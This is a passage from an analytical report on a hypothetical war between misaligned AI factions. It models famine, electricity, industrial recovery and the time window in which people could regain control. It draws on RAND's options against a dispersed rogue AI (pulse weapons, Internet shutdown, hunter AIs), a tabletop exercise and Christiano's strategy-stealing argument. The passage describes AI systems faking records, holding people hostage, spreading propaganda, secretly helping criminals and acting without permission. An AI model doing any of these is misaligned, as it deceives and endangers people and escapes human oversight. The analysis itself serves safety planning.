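ALLFED's researchers and others have also studied foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot, but lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could cope if all farming stopped. Large food reserves would give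 Americans time to build up the production of alternative foods. To isolate the effects of losing agriculture, the study assumes that infrastructure is undamaged, but it acknowledges that an armed conflict would damage it.

Each famine study therefore assumes that people keep some important resource. In Xia's study, farmers lose sunlight but keep their fertiliser and machines, while in Moersdorf's they lose industry but keep sunlight. In the study of a total loss of agriculture, people have no farms but still have factories. A war between AI factions could take away sunlight and industry together, and simply adding the separate losses would not give the combined effect.

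### What people and machines need

The IEA estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. If a war destroyed nine tenths of the world's electricity supply, the remaining tenth would still be more than six times what data centres used in 2024. The factions would not lose computing power for lack of electricity, provided that enough of it reached their data centres.

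In 2024 the world used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person, including what factories and offices used. If 10% of that supply survived and data centres still used 1.5% of the 2024 total, about 300 kilowatt-hours a year would be left for each person, or 0.8 a day. That is about what one refrigerator uses, and it would also have to power water pumps, hospitals and all industry.

Diverting electricity from people to machines would hurt people even in a much smaller disaster. If an AI faction had taken 1 GW for a data centre when Ukraine had only 10.5 GW, everyone else would have lost nearly a tenth of the remaining supply. Ukraine's officials put hospitals and water first when electricity was short, but a faction fighting for survival would probably put its own chips first.

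Getting power to the right places is a serious problem, as it was in November 2026, when nuclear plants had to cut their output. Unlike a city of several million people, which cannot move next to a power station, factions could partly avoid the problem by building power stations beside their data centres, although this would give their enemies a more compact target.

| What is lost | Effect on people | Effect on an AI faction |
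|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Deaths within days | Little, unless a data centre uses the water for cooling |
| Food | Deaths within weeks or months | None, except through its human workers |
| Heat in a hard winter | Illness and deaths within days | None, and cold air makes cooling easier |
| Medicine | Deaths within days or weeks among those who depend on insulin, for example | None, except through its human workers |
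| Electricity | Loss of most of the above in modern cities | Computers stop at once but can restart later |
| Chip factories | Hardly any direct danger to life | Decline over years as chips fail |

In the last two rows, people have the long-run advantage. About 730 million people had no electricity at home in 2024, according to the IEA, and they still farmed, traded and raised children. People are spread across every inhabited continent, including places that no faction would have reason to bomb, and they can reproduce without factories. If no faction could ever make chips again, people would eventually outlast the AIs.

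Over the first few years, though, people are more vulnerable than the AI factions to losing almost everything a large war destroys. The factions lose more only when attackers carefully target data centres and leave electricity, food and water alone. Such a war is possible, but each faction would have to avoid attacking the power supply its rival depends on, or find data centres with their own power stations to attack.

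### Survivors who could take back control

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined hypothetical catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of humanity. She thought extinction was unlikely even in the last case, which would leave about 800,000 people, because survivors would live in many separate places and could use the food and tools left behind. Some groups would only have to live long enough to learn to farm.

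Regaining control from AI factions is much harder than avoiding extinction. If 90% of people died, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as lived in 1750. But if the survivors were searching for food in separate regions, they could hardly meet the survival condition, which requires engineers, weapons, communications and a common authority. Ukraine had all of these in its worst winter of the war, and it did not have a famine.

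A famine would also kill people unevenly. In the loss-of-industry model, yields fall most in heavily industrialised farming regions, which are home to many of the engineers and armed forces who could act against a faction. Most African countries would lose less food, so their people might be the most likely to survive. But those countries have few of the world's data centres, and survivors there might be the least able to reach the factions' remaining hardware because they would be far from it.

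By the formula for exhaustion, if a war destroys four fifths of people's strength, people gain only if it destroys more than four fifths of the strongest faction's. In the largest war Xia models, famine kills about four fifths of humanity. Strength also depends on organisation, so a well-organised fifth of humanity could be stronger than a chaotic half. But famine tends to destroy organisation too, since officials, soldiers and engineers have to feed their own families first.

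The famine would also come at a bad time for people trying to regain control. Most of the deaths in Xia's model come within two years of the war, and harvests are worst in about the third and fourth years. If the factions needed five years to recover, people would spend most of that time in the worst of the famine. An aligned AI with its own power supply would not need food, but it would still need people or machines to act for it. After a war like the one in Ukraine, by contrast, people could begin to organise within weeks.

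## How fast chips, power and factories could be rebuilt

People could begin to organise within weeks of a war like the one in Ukraine, but a severe famine would occupy them for years. Even a few weeks might be too slow if the AI factions recover faster.

### The length of the window

Let *R* be people's strength just after the war divided by that of the strongest surviving faction, or by that of all the factions together if they would join forces. *R* = 1 means that the two are equal. Suppose that the faction's strength then grows at a steady rate *a* each year and people's at a rate *h* (here a growth rate, and no longer the share of strength that people lose in the war). After *t* years the ratio is *R* × e^((*h* − *a*)*t*), and the window closes when it has fallen to 1. Solving for *t* gives its length:

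*T* = ln(*R*)/(*a* − *h*)

A faction that doubles its strength every year has *a* = ln 2, or about 0.69. If *R* = 4 and people's strength grows 3% a year, then *T* = 1.39/(0.69 − 0.03), or about 2 years. If the faction takes five years to double, *a* is about 0.14 and the window lasts about 13 years. The table gives the window in years for other cases, with the same 3% growth for people.

| Time the faction takes to double | *R* = 1.6 | *R* = 4 | *R* = 16 |
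|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 5 years | 4.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |

When the factions grow much faster than people, each doubling of people's lead means the factions take roughly one more doubling time to catch up. If the factions double yearly, a war that leaves people sixteen times as strong as the factions instead of four times therefore adds only about two years. With a fourfold lead, people would gain slightly more time if the factions took two years to double instead of one.

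If *R* is below 1, the logarithm is negative and there is no window, because the faction starts ahead and pulls further away. People can catch up only if the faction shrinks or grows more slowly than they do. For example, if nobody can make chips any more, the faction loses about a tenth of its strength each year as its chips fail, and people begin half as strong as the faction, then they draw level after ln(0.5)/(−0.1 − 0.03), or about five years. They would have to live through those years under a stronger opponent.

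A damaged faction would probably recover in jumps rather than grow steadily. It could restart some sites within days of getting the power back, but others only when new equipment arrived, which Yandex reportedly expected to take up to six months.

### Recovery under bombing and after defeat

German arms output rose for more than two years while Allied bombers attacked German industry. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* gives the official index, which started at 100 when Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, rose to 230 two years later, and reached a record 330 in July 1944. On average, output doubled about every 17 months. If AI factions recovered at that rate, people with *R* = 4 would have about three years.

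Tooze treats the "armaments miracle" as partly propaganda, and two thirds of the last jump came from a single emergency programme for fighter aircraft. Germany moved steel and workers into weapons and used millions of forced labourers, while its economy as a whole grew far more slowly than arms production. An AI faction could also shift whatever industry it had left into weapons, so its military strength might recover well before its economy did.

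German output collapsed after Allied bombers concentrated on fuel and railways. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), synthetic fuel plants produced an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks began in spring 1944, and 17,000 tons that September. Engineers kept repairing the largest plants, but the bombers returned. They hit the Leuna works 22 times, and its output averaged 9% of capacity over the period of those attacks. *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (Meilinger, 2011) describes the result as a cascading failure throughout the German economy.

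An attacker who picks the right target and keeps striking it can therefore keep an industry's output down almost indefinitely, although this is expensive. The United States bought 34,625 heavy bombers during the Second World War, for about 5% of its spending on armaments. The factions might do this to each other for as long as they fought. Once they were too exhausted to continue, the strikes would stop and repairs would start to last.

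Japanese cities recovered from worse damage. American bombing had destroyed almost half of the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted and two thirds of their productive capacity. In *Bones, Bombs and Break Points* (2001), Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 Japanese cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth afterwards, using deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the effect of the bombing. The typical city had regained its former share of Japan's population by 1960. After allowing for how fast each city had grown before the war, the typical city had made up about three quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. The four worst-hit cities grew by between 55% and 96%, and government money for rebuilding explained less than one percentage point of that growth.

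Even Hiroshima returned to its old growth path, though the bomb had killed at least a fifth of its people. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, find that the pattern of where people lived and worked in the city recovered within five years. They attribute this to the benefits people and firms get from being close together, but their model also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovers. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, but those in East Germany did not, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

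These results concern where people lived, not how much they produced. A city can regain its share of the population while the whole country is still poor. The results do suggest why destroyed industry can return to the same place, since the harbours, flat land and most of the inhabitants were still there. The comparable asset for a chip industry is its engineers, whom a war could kill or scatter.

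In the 1970s, the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler studied how long whole countries take to recover from war. They projected each country's pre-war growth forward and found that defeated great powers returned to their projected path in roughly 15 to 20 years, a recovery they called the phoenix factor. Germany roughly fits this pattern, since it was again a threat to Poland 21 years after its defeat in the First World War.

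*Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective* (Kugler and Arbetman, 1989) examines the economist Mancur Olson's explanation for faster economic growth after defeat. He argued that defeat breaks up interest groups that had been protecting themselves from competition. An AI faction with no cartels or trade unions would not get this benefit, but such groups would not have been holding it back before the war either.

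Later work suggests that the phoenix factor applies mainly to rich countries. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, 2013) examined the most severe wars since 1920. The most developed countries recovered within a generation, less developed ones recovered only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty. Foreign aid made little difference to the most developed countries, could help the less developed ones, and helped the least developed only if it was massive and sustained.

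Returning to the pre-war trend also proves little if a country was already in crisis before the war, because that trend was poor. *The economic consequences of war* (Chupilkin and Kóczán, 2022) instead compares each country with a weighted mixture of similar countries at peace. Its database covers almost 400 wars. Five years after the end of a war on a country's own soil, its productivity had recovered, but its population was still about 4% smaller than the comparison and its stock of buildings and machines about 9% smaller. Income per person was about 2 percentage points behind after wars between states and 10 points behind after civil wars. In the paper's data, 58% of civil wars were followed by another within six years. If AI factions fought as often, each new war would set their recovery back again.

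*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 years of data from 60 economies. After a war of average intensity begins, output where the fighting takes place falls to nearly 10% below its earlier trend in about the fourth year. It is still 5% below in the eighth year and takes about twelve years to recover fully. Countries that fight only abroad show no loss of output on average. An AI faction that kept the fighting away from its own factories might fare as well as these countries, while the people living on the battlefield would need about twelve years to recover.

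Most of these wars did far less damage than a war that exhausted two world powers would, and most countries could trade with others at peace. Even the fastest recoveries depended on people who already knew how to run the factories.

### What a faction would have to replace

A faction's recovery would be limited by whichever essential part took longest to replace. These were the typical waits in 2026, when the rush to build data centres had lengthened many of them.

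| Part | Where most of it comes from | Time to get more | Work that people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Taiwan, with some from South Korea and the United States | Three to four years for a new factory | Engineers tune and repair the machines |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | One Dutch company | More than a year for each machine | Specialists assemble them and install them at the customer's site |
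| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, two of them South Korean | Two to three years for a new factory | Much the same as for processors |
| Large transformers | China, South Korea, Europe and others | Two to four years | Workers wind the copper and stack the steel, much of it by hand |
| Large gas turbines | Three companies, American, German and Japanese | Up to five years or more | Foundries cast the blades and crews assemble them |
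| Solar panels and batteries | Mainly China | Months | Crews install them |

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors. A silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, so even an undamaged factory restarting from nothing would deliver no chips for that long. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and took nearly four years to reach volume production there, in peacetime, with funding in place and experienced staff flown in from Taiwan.

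The lithography machines would be harder to replace. They print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. It delivers about 50 of these machines a year and there are roughly 300 in the world, so replacing all of them at that pace would take about six years if ASML and its suppliers survived. A faction could use older machines, which are far more numerous. Chinese factories already make fairly advanced chips with them, but those chips use more electricity for the same work.

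An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. A faction that held every processor factory in Taiwan still could not build a working machine if its rival had destroyed the memory plants.

Power would be less of an obstacle than the long waits for transformers and turbines suggest. A faction that had lost nine tenths of its chips would need only a tenth of the electricity, and after most wars that much would probably survive somewhere. It could also buy or seize solar panels, batteries and diesel generators of the kind Ukrainian towns used. Chips would take the longest to replace, and they are made in the fewest places.

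These are peacetime figures, and a determined owner could shorten some of them. Part of the wait for a transformer is time spent behind other customers, and a faction at war could ignore that queue. Practice also helps. Chupilkin and Kóczán cite research finding that American Liberty cargo ships took 55% less labour to build in 1944 than in 1941. But a wartime owner would be ordering from suppliers that were also damaged.

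If the factions make no progress for *D* years and then grow at the rate *a*, while people grow slowly throughout at the rate *h*, the window becomes *D* + (ln *R* + *hD*)/(*a* − *h*). With *R* = 4, three years without chip factories, and factions that then double every year, the window lasts just over five years instead of two.

A faction might recover sooner by using its old chips more efficiently. According to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year. If that pace continued through a war, a faction with no new chips could still double the AI work it got from its old ones each year. Progress would probably be slower in practice, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms also would not replace destroyed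 drones or robots. If people held an aligned AI and some chips, they could use the same improvements.

### While AI needs people

In 2026 people do essential work on every line of the table. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees and ASML more than 40,000, not counting their thousands of suppliers. As long as industry needs these workers, a faction's industry cannot recover much faster than the people who operate it, and *a* stays close to *h*. If the factions grew 5% a year, people grew 3% and *R* were 4, the window would last 69 years.

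Slow growth would preserve a faction's lead just as well, so if *R* were 0.5 after the war, people would remain subordinate for as long, unless they found a way to use the factions' need for them. When growth is slow, who is ahead at the end of the war therefore matters much more than how quickly each side rebuilds.

People would have a good deal of bargaining power, because much of what chip engineers know is not in any manual, and a faction that had just lost its factories would need thousands of them for years. The engineers could refuse to work, work slowly, or ask for something in return, such as control over where the new chips went. But a strike would have to hold in several countries at once, and hungry workers are easy to bribe. The factions would bid against each other for engineers, as three emperors once did for Polish soldiers, and the engineers might gain privileges for themselves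 without gaining control for anyone else.

A faction could also get more out of the same workers by directing them. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, before robots did any of the work.

1. Workers with expert AI guidance might each produce about twice as much.
2. Better-run organisations might triple output.
3. More people in manual work might double it again.

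The product is twelve, which the essay rounds to ten. If the rise took five years, output would double about every 18 months, and people with *R* = 4 would have a little over three years instead of decades. David Manheim, who researches risk and policy, objected that the estimate relies on workers' abilities being spread fairly evenly around an average. If the best workers are many times better than the rest, AI guidance that brought everyone closer to their level could raise output far more.

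A war would reduce these gains. The second factor depends on organisations still having suppliers and transport. The third depends on people being able to leave office jobs for factories, but after a famine many of them would be dead or growing food. People with an aligned AI could also direct labour in the same way, perhaps more easily, since workers would have less reason to resist them.

### Once AI can do without people

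Self-sufficient AI would remove that leverage. Cotra considers it plausible within five to ten years of January 2026, and Lee expects it decades later. The timing condition depends almost entirely on whose estimate is closer and when the war begins.

Damon Binder's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, published by Forethought, estimates how long a set of factories would take to make a second set once robots can build robots. It uses input-output tables, which list how much steel, electricity, machinery and labour each industry needs to make its products. If labour costs nothing and industry reinvests its output in expansion, the tables imply a maximum sustainable growth rate. Binder estimates that industry would double roughly every year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation.

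The world's buildings and machines are worth roughly three or four times its yearly output, so reinvesting all of that output would double them only about every three years, after wear and tear. But much of that wealth is houses, roads and shops, which machines do not need. Binder argues that a fast-growing economy would build cheap, disposable infrastructure, and such an economy could plausibly double each year.

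Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons to expect physical growth to begin later and go more slowly than growth in AI abilities. First, robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, more slowly than AI algorithms. Second, a developer can run many copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but somebody has to build each robot before it can help build the next.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with doubling times of a week. They describe a first phase in which AI directs human labour, a second in which machines replicate themselves without human help, and a third in which manufacturing becomes atomically precise. At *R* = 4, weekly doubling would close the window in two weeks.

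In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar treat how fast living things reproduce as a limit on how fast self-replicating machines could double in number. A reader of the LessWrong copy asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, since a superintelligence could probably design a better robot than biology has. The objection seems right, but it matters little for people hoping to act before industry is rebuilt, because they could do no more in two weeks than in two days.

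Current robot production gives some reason to expect slower growth. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts about 16,000 humanoid robots built in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Across all kinds of robot, the average doubling time is about three years. Most parts are easy to get, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, exact movement, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. At the present pace, production would reach that limit in two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

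Output of a new product can also double quickly because its motors, metal and electronics come from a huge existing industry. After a war between AI factions, that industry would be missing. The forecasts of yearly or weekly doubling all start from an undamaged economy, and none accounts for continued bombing by a rival.

The factions would restart at different times. With yearly doubling, a faction that began two years before its rival would be four times as strong when the rival began. It could then finish the war with few losses and turn its attention to people. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, and a faction that left farmland or power stations to people while its rival used everything would fall behind.

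A war could also end a faction's self-sufficiency. A self-sufficient faction needs every stage of its supply chain, from quartz mines to lithography, and has no peaceful neighbour to sell it a missing part. If its rival destroyed the only factory that made an essential machine, its robots would have to rebuild that factory while their own chips wore out, or it would need human engineers again. That would give people back some leverage if any of them still knew how to do the work, but few would if robots had been running the factories for twenty years.

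## What survivors could do in the window: RAND's study of a dispersed AI

Even a window of several years would help little if people couldn't stop what was left of the factions. Turning off one data centre would not stop a widely copied AI. Claude and ChatGPT already run in several, as Vox notes in an article on how people might shut down a rogue AI. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

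Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. His rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintainers, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It is close to a self-sufficient AI faction, except that it has no rival, and people still have their governments, armies and networks when they act.

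### Three ways to fight an AI that is everywhere

The most drastic option is to try to destroy the hardware the AI runs on by exploding nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, causing voltage surges that could damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.

Vermeer thinks this would make sense only if four things were true.

1. The pulse would have to disable enough hardware. Ordinary building materials weaken it, many devices have some protection against surges, and nobody can measure the real effect without trying it.
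2. The United States would need enough weapons. It might have enough for a limited number of known sites, but a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds.
3. The pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have wrecked the power supply, communications and computers they needed to fight it.
4. Other nuclear powers would have to hold back, although the attack would look to them like the start of a nuclear war.

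He considers it very unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If people knew where the AI's hardware was, they would probably do better to cut off its electricity.

Shutting down the Internet would stop the AI from copying itself further and keep its copies from coordinating. A government could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic between networks or look up website names, or it could physically disconnect the main exchanges and undersea cables. But no single organisation controls the Internet, and many of the companies that run its backbone are outside the United States. Website names exist for people's convenience, so a capable AI could probably manage without them. Disconnecting the cables would take thousands of workers at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through by satellite and private lines.

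Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, and organise that without the Internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces would lose much of what they depend on.

Vermeer's last option is to use other software against the AI. One kind, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist and calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up capacity that the AI needs. It would have to keep adapting, because a capable AI would try to remove it. Ideally people could switch it off after the crisis, but the AI might discover the off switch and use it first.

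The other kind is a "hunter/killer AI" that finds the rogue AI and deletes it. The hunter may need a good deal of independence to outwit an unrestricted opponent, but the more independence people give it, the less sure they can be of controlling it. Its advantage is compute, because it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI might have to run on machines whose owners are trying to remove it. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are highly speculative, and a hunter could escape control and become a second rogue AI.

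He suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then restricting the Internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. This order makes sense because a hunter AI needs a working network to reach its targets. Even so, he concludes that existing tools probably would not work. He also concludes that countries should plan a joint response before any crisis and that prevention matters most.

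According to the essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another RAND paper is more hopeful about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligent AI. The essay adds that this protection, if it worked, would also protect people from a government, company or criminal that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

### The same options after a war

Vermeer wanted options with global reach, so he left out cutting the power to individual data centres. He also left out missile strikes on power stations and computing sites, which he thought would be hard to carry out globally. A war between AI factions could make these local methods much more useful. If a few dozen data centres survived, soldiers could go to them. In a region without public electricity, a building that used several megawatts would be easy to spot. People who held or destroyed the chips would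 not have to delete every copy of a faction's model, because copies on disks would be useless without hardware to run them.

However, the surviving sites would also be the hardest to attack. Suppose that the factions begin with 100 data centres, 10 of them underground or heavily guarded, and that the war destroys 95% of the ordinary sites and 20% of the protected ones. That leaves four or five ordinary sites and eight protected ones. The total has fallen by about seven eighths, but most of the sites that people could not have destroyed before the war remain.

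| Option | What a war might make easier | What a war might make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | There are fewer targets and less working infrastructure to ruin | The remaining hardware is better protected, and the weapons or their crews may be gone |
| Internet shutdown | Much of the network is already down | Survivors need the remaining links to organise |
| AI tools | The factions have less spare compute, so losing some of it hurts them more | People may have no data centre to run the tools and no network to spread them |

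The pulse might kill more people than it would have before the war, even though there would be less equipment left to destroy. A town without a power grid might depend on a few generators, pumps and radios, and if the pulse ruined them, neighbours might no longer be able to send replacements. The danger of nuclear retaliation would shrink only if few governments could still launch missiles, and those governments might be harder to warn. A faction that controlled missiles would also have little reason to hold back once its last hardware was under attack.

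Vermeer's objection that an Internet shutdown merely contains the AI is weaker after a war. A faction trying to rebuild would need to coordinate mines, factories and data centres in different places, and cutting its links could slow that work. By the earlier formula, each year of delay before the factions start growing again lengthens the window by about a year. But people might be unable to shut down the remaining links, because the companies that ran them could have collapsed and their staff could be dead or out of reach.

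The case for a hunter AI would probably be weaker after a war between AI factions. In Vermeer's study, the hunter's main advantage is that it has data centres while the rogue AI has to scavenge for computers. If the factions held most of the world's power before the war, they would also have owned most of the data centres, and the survivors would be the ones scavenging. A hunter that removed one faction from a group of computers might also clear them for the other, so people would have to guard every machine they cleaned or attack both factions at about the same time.

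### Knowing whom to fight

RAND has also tested how officials might respond when they do not know who has attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the American president's most senior security advisers, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government leaders or staff, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

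The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

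The players' choices in the first turn depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | How they would treat China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | As an enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | As a desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly before the AI spreads | As an essential partner |

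The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close help against a rogue AI. The players therefore wanted better ways to identify an attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

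Suppose, as an invented example, that a response aimed at the right attacker is worth 10, one aimed at the wrong attacker is worth −10, and a cautious step is worth 3 in either case. The aimed response is then better only if the players are more than 65% sure who attacked them. Fear of further attacks could tempt them to act with less certainty, and Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about more attacks pushed players towards aggressive responses.

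The exercise is weak evidence about how much identifying the attacker matters compared with other factors, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and players predictably asked for it. The second turn was also prepared in advance, so the exercise could not show whether the players' chosen responses would have worked. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players identify the attacker quickly, which would be a better test.

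Players learned the attacker's identity in the second turn, but many thought an effective response to AI agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for recovery.

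Identification would be harder still in a war between AI factions. Each faction would gain if people blamed its attacks on its rival or on a human government, and AI agents can fake their records, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. People who struck the wrong faction could use up their few weapons and let the other one win. They would also have to judge whether both factions were exhausted or only pretending to be.

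### Could an aligned AI keep up?

An aligned AI could help with all of this by searching for hidden hardware, planning attacks and detecting forged evidence far faster than people could. But it would stay useful only if it kept up with the factions as they rebuilt.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think it could. He took the name from an argument in game theory about games where an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Both would be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a method.

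Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or compute, so that people can collect it before deciding how to use it. They also need an aligned AI that plans as well as the misaligned one, which could otherwise think of strategies they could not copy.

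Suppose people and their aligned AIs hold 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds 1%. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part exactly as the misaligned AI uses its own. If all 100 parts have the same prospects, each will end up with 1% of the total influence on average, so people can expect to keep 99%.

The argument covers only how people could keep their share, not how they could increase it. In the invented example from the start of the report, people have a strength of 10 against two factions of 100 each, about 5% of the total. An aligned AI that copied the factions perfectly would keep people at 5%. If war then reduced the factions to 5 each and people to 8, people's share would rise to 44%. Copying could preserve that gain, but the war would have to produce it first.

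Copying also changes the length of the window. If an aligned AI lets people's strength grow as fast as the factions', the window never closes. If their strength grows almost as fast, the window can still be long. The table assumes that people begin four times as strong as the factions and that the factions double every year.

| Growth rate of people's strength, compared with the factions' | Length of the window |
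|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| Half | 4 years |
| Nine tenths | 20 years |
| Equal | It never closes |

The gap between nine tenths and one half amounts to 16 years, so even moderate handicaps for an aligned AI would matter greatly.

### The handicaps of protecting people

An aligned AI's most serious handicap is that it has people to protect. It would have to use part of its strength to provide their food, water and shelter, while a self-sufficient faction could put everything into growth. If people and their AI began the window with a strength of 8 and used 40% of it to keep the population alive, they would have 4.8 left to fight with, slightly less than one faction's 5.

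A misaligned AI could also hold people hostage. Christiano includes threats to kill people among ten ways his assumption could fail. An aligned AI might be unable to make the same threat, because its rival may have nobody it wants to keep alive. It could threaten the rival's hardware, but a rival with a backup would fear that much less.

An aligned AI would also refuse some of the methods open to its rival. It would not release a virus or cut off a city's water to weaken a faction's human workers. This matters less when the targets are machines, because an aligned AI could bomb a data centre as readily as a misaligned one, provided nobody lived beside it or depended on it. Its scruples would put it at the greatest disadvantage while the factions still needed human workers, since many attacks on a faction would then also hurt people.

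Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the same forum, raised a different objection, that there is a basic conflict between letting people correct an AI and making it able to compete. An aligned AI that defers to people will respect their mistakes, which misaligned AIs can exploit. People might also fail to understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to approve of copying it.

Christiano replied that he meant an AI that could follow a broad instruction, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than one that carries out narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Wei Dai suspected him of assuming narrow wishes when he argued that the AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions belonged to one step of training, and that the finished AI would follow what its users really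 preferred, which their first answers might not capture. Other readers still found the distinction confusing, and one listed six senses in which a preference could be "short" or "long".

In a war, an aligned AI might conclude that it must abandon a city's power station to save its own data centre. If it waited for a committee to agree, it could lose both, but if it acted without asking, people would have to trust it with the kind of decision that a misaligned AI would most like to make for them. Giving it general permission in advance would help only if people had foreseen the choice.

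People may also care less about the distant future than the factions do. Christiano thought this might give misaligned AIs a one-time advantage at the start without changing the basic argument, while Wei Dai thought even that could lose people much of the future's potential value. After a destructive war, the disadvantage would probably recur every year, because hungry people would need to use their fuel and labour to grow food while a faction used its own to make chips. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Survivors would be especially likely to do so if a faction offered them food and electricity.

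### Strengths of each kind of AI

The AI Futures Project's scenario, in which rival AIs settle instead of fighting, comes with a list of advantages for each kind of AI. Aligned AIs benefit from telling the truth, because investigators can eventually find the gaps in a false story. They also get human support if people work out which AIs are aligned. In the scenario this support is decisive, because it gives Elara-3 America's compute.

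Misaligned AIs can exploit any field in which causing harm is easier than preventing it, such as biological weapons or hacking. They can also act without asking permission or obeying the law. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals so that governments will hire it to fight crime. Elara-3 would either not consider doing this or would ask first. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also spread propaganda without concern for honesty.

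Not all of these advantages would survive a war. Truth helps most when people have time to investigate, and in a short window they might have to act on a first impression. Human support would matter most while the factions still needed engineers, who could help the aligned AI instead of a misaligned one. Later, people could still guard sites, carry equipment and supply local knowledge. The freedom to act at once would help a misaligned AI most in the first days after the fighting, when survivors were still finding out who was alive and in charge.

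### What has to exist before the war

Most of what an aligned AI would need takes longer to build than the window might last. In the scenario, the methods for checking how data centres use their chips work only because people invested in them beforehand. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, that governments help protect model weights from theft, and that both coordinate across borders.

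An AI that accepts people's authority also needs somebody in authority, as an army does. Byzantium outlasted Persia partly because its commanders still had an emperor to obey. If a president is dead and two generals give opposite orders, the AI has to know whom to obey, and it has to be able to recognise a forged order. People would have to settle a line of succession and a secure way to confirm orders in advance. One group of players in Robot Insurgency wanted separate, trusted channels because a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Players also asked for a detailed response plan and backup systems for finance, food and health care.

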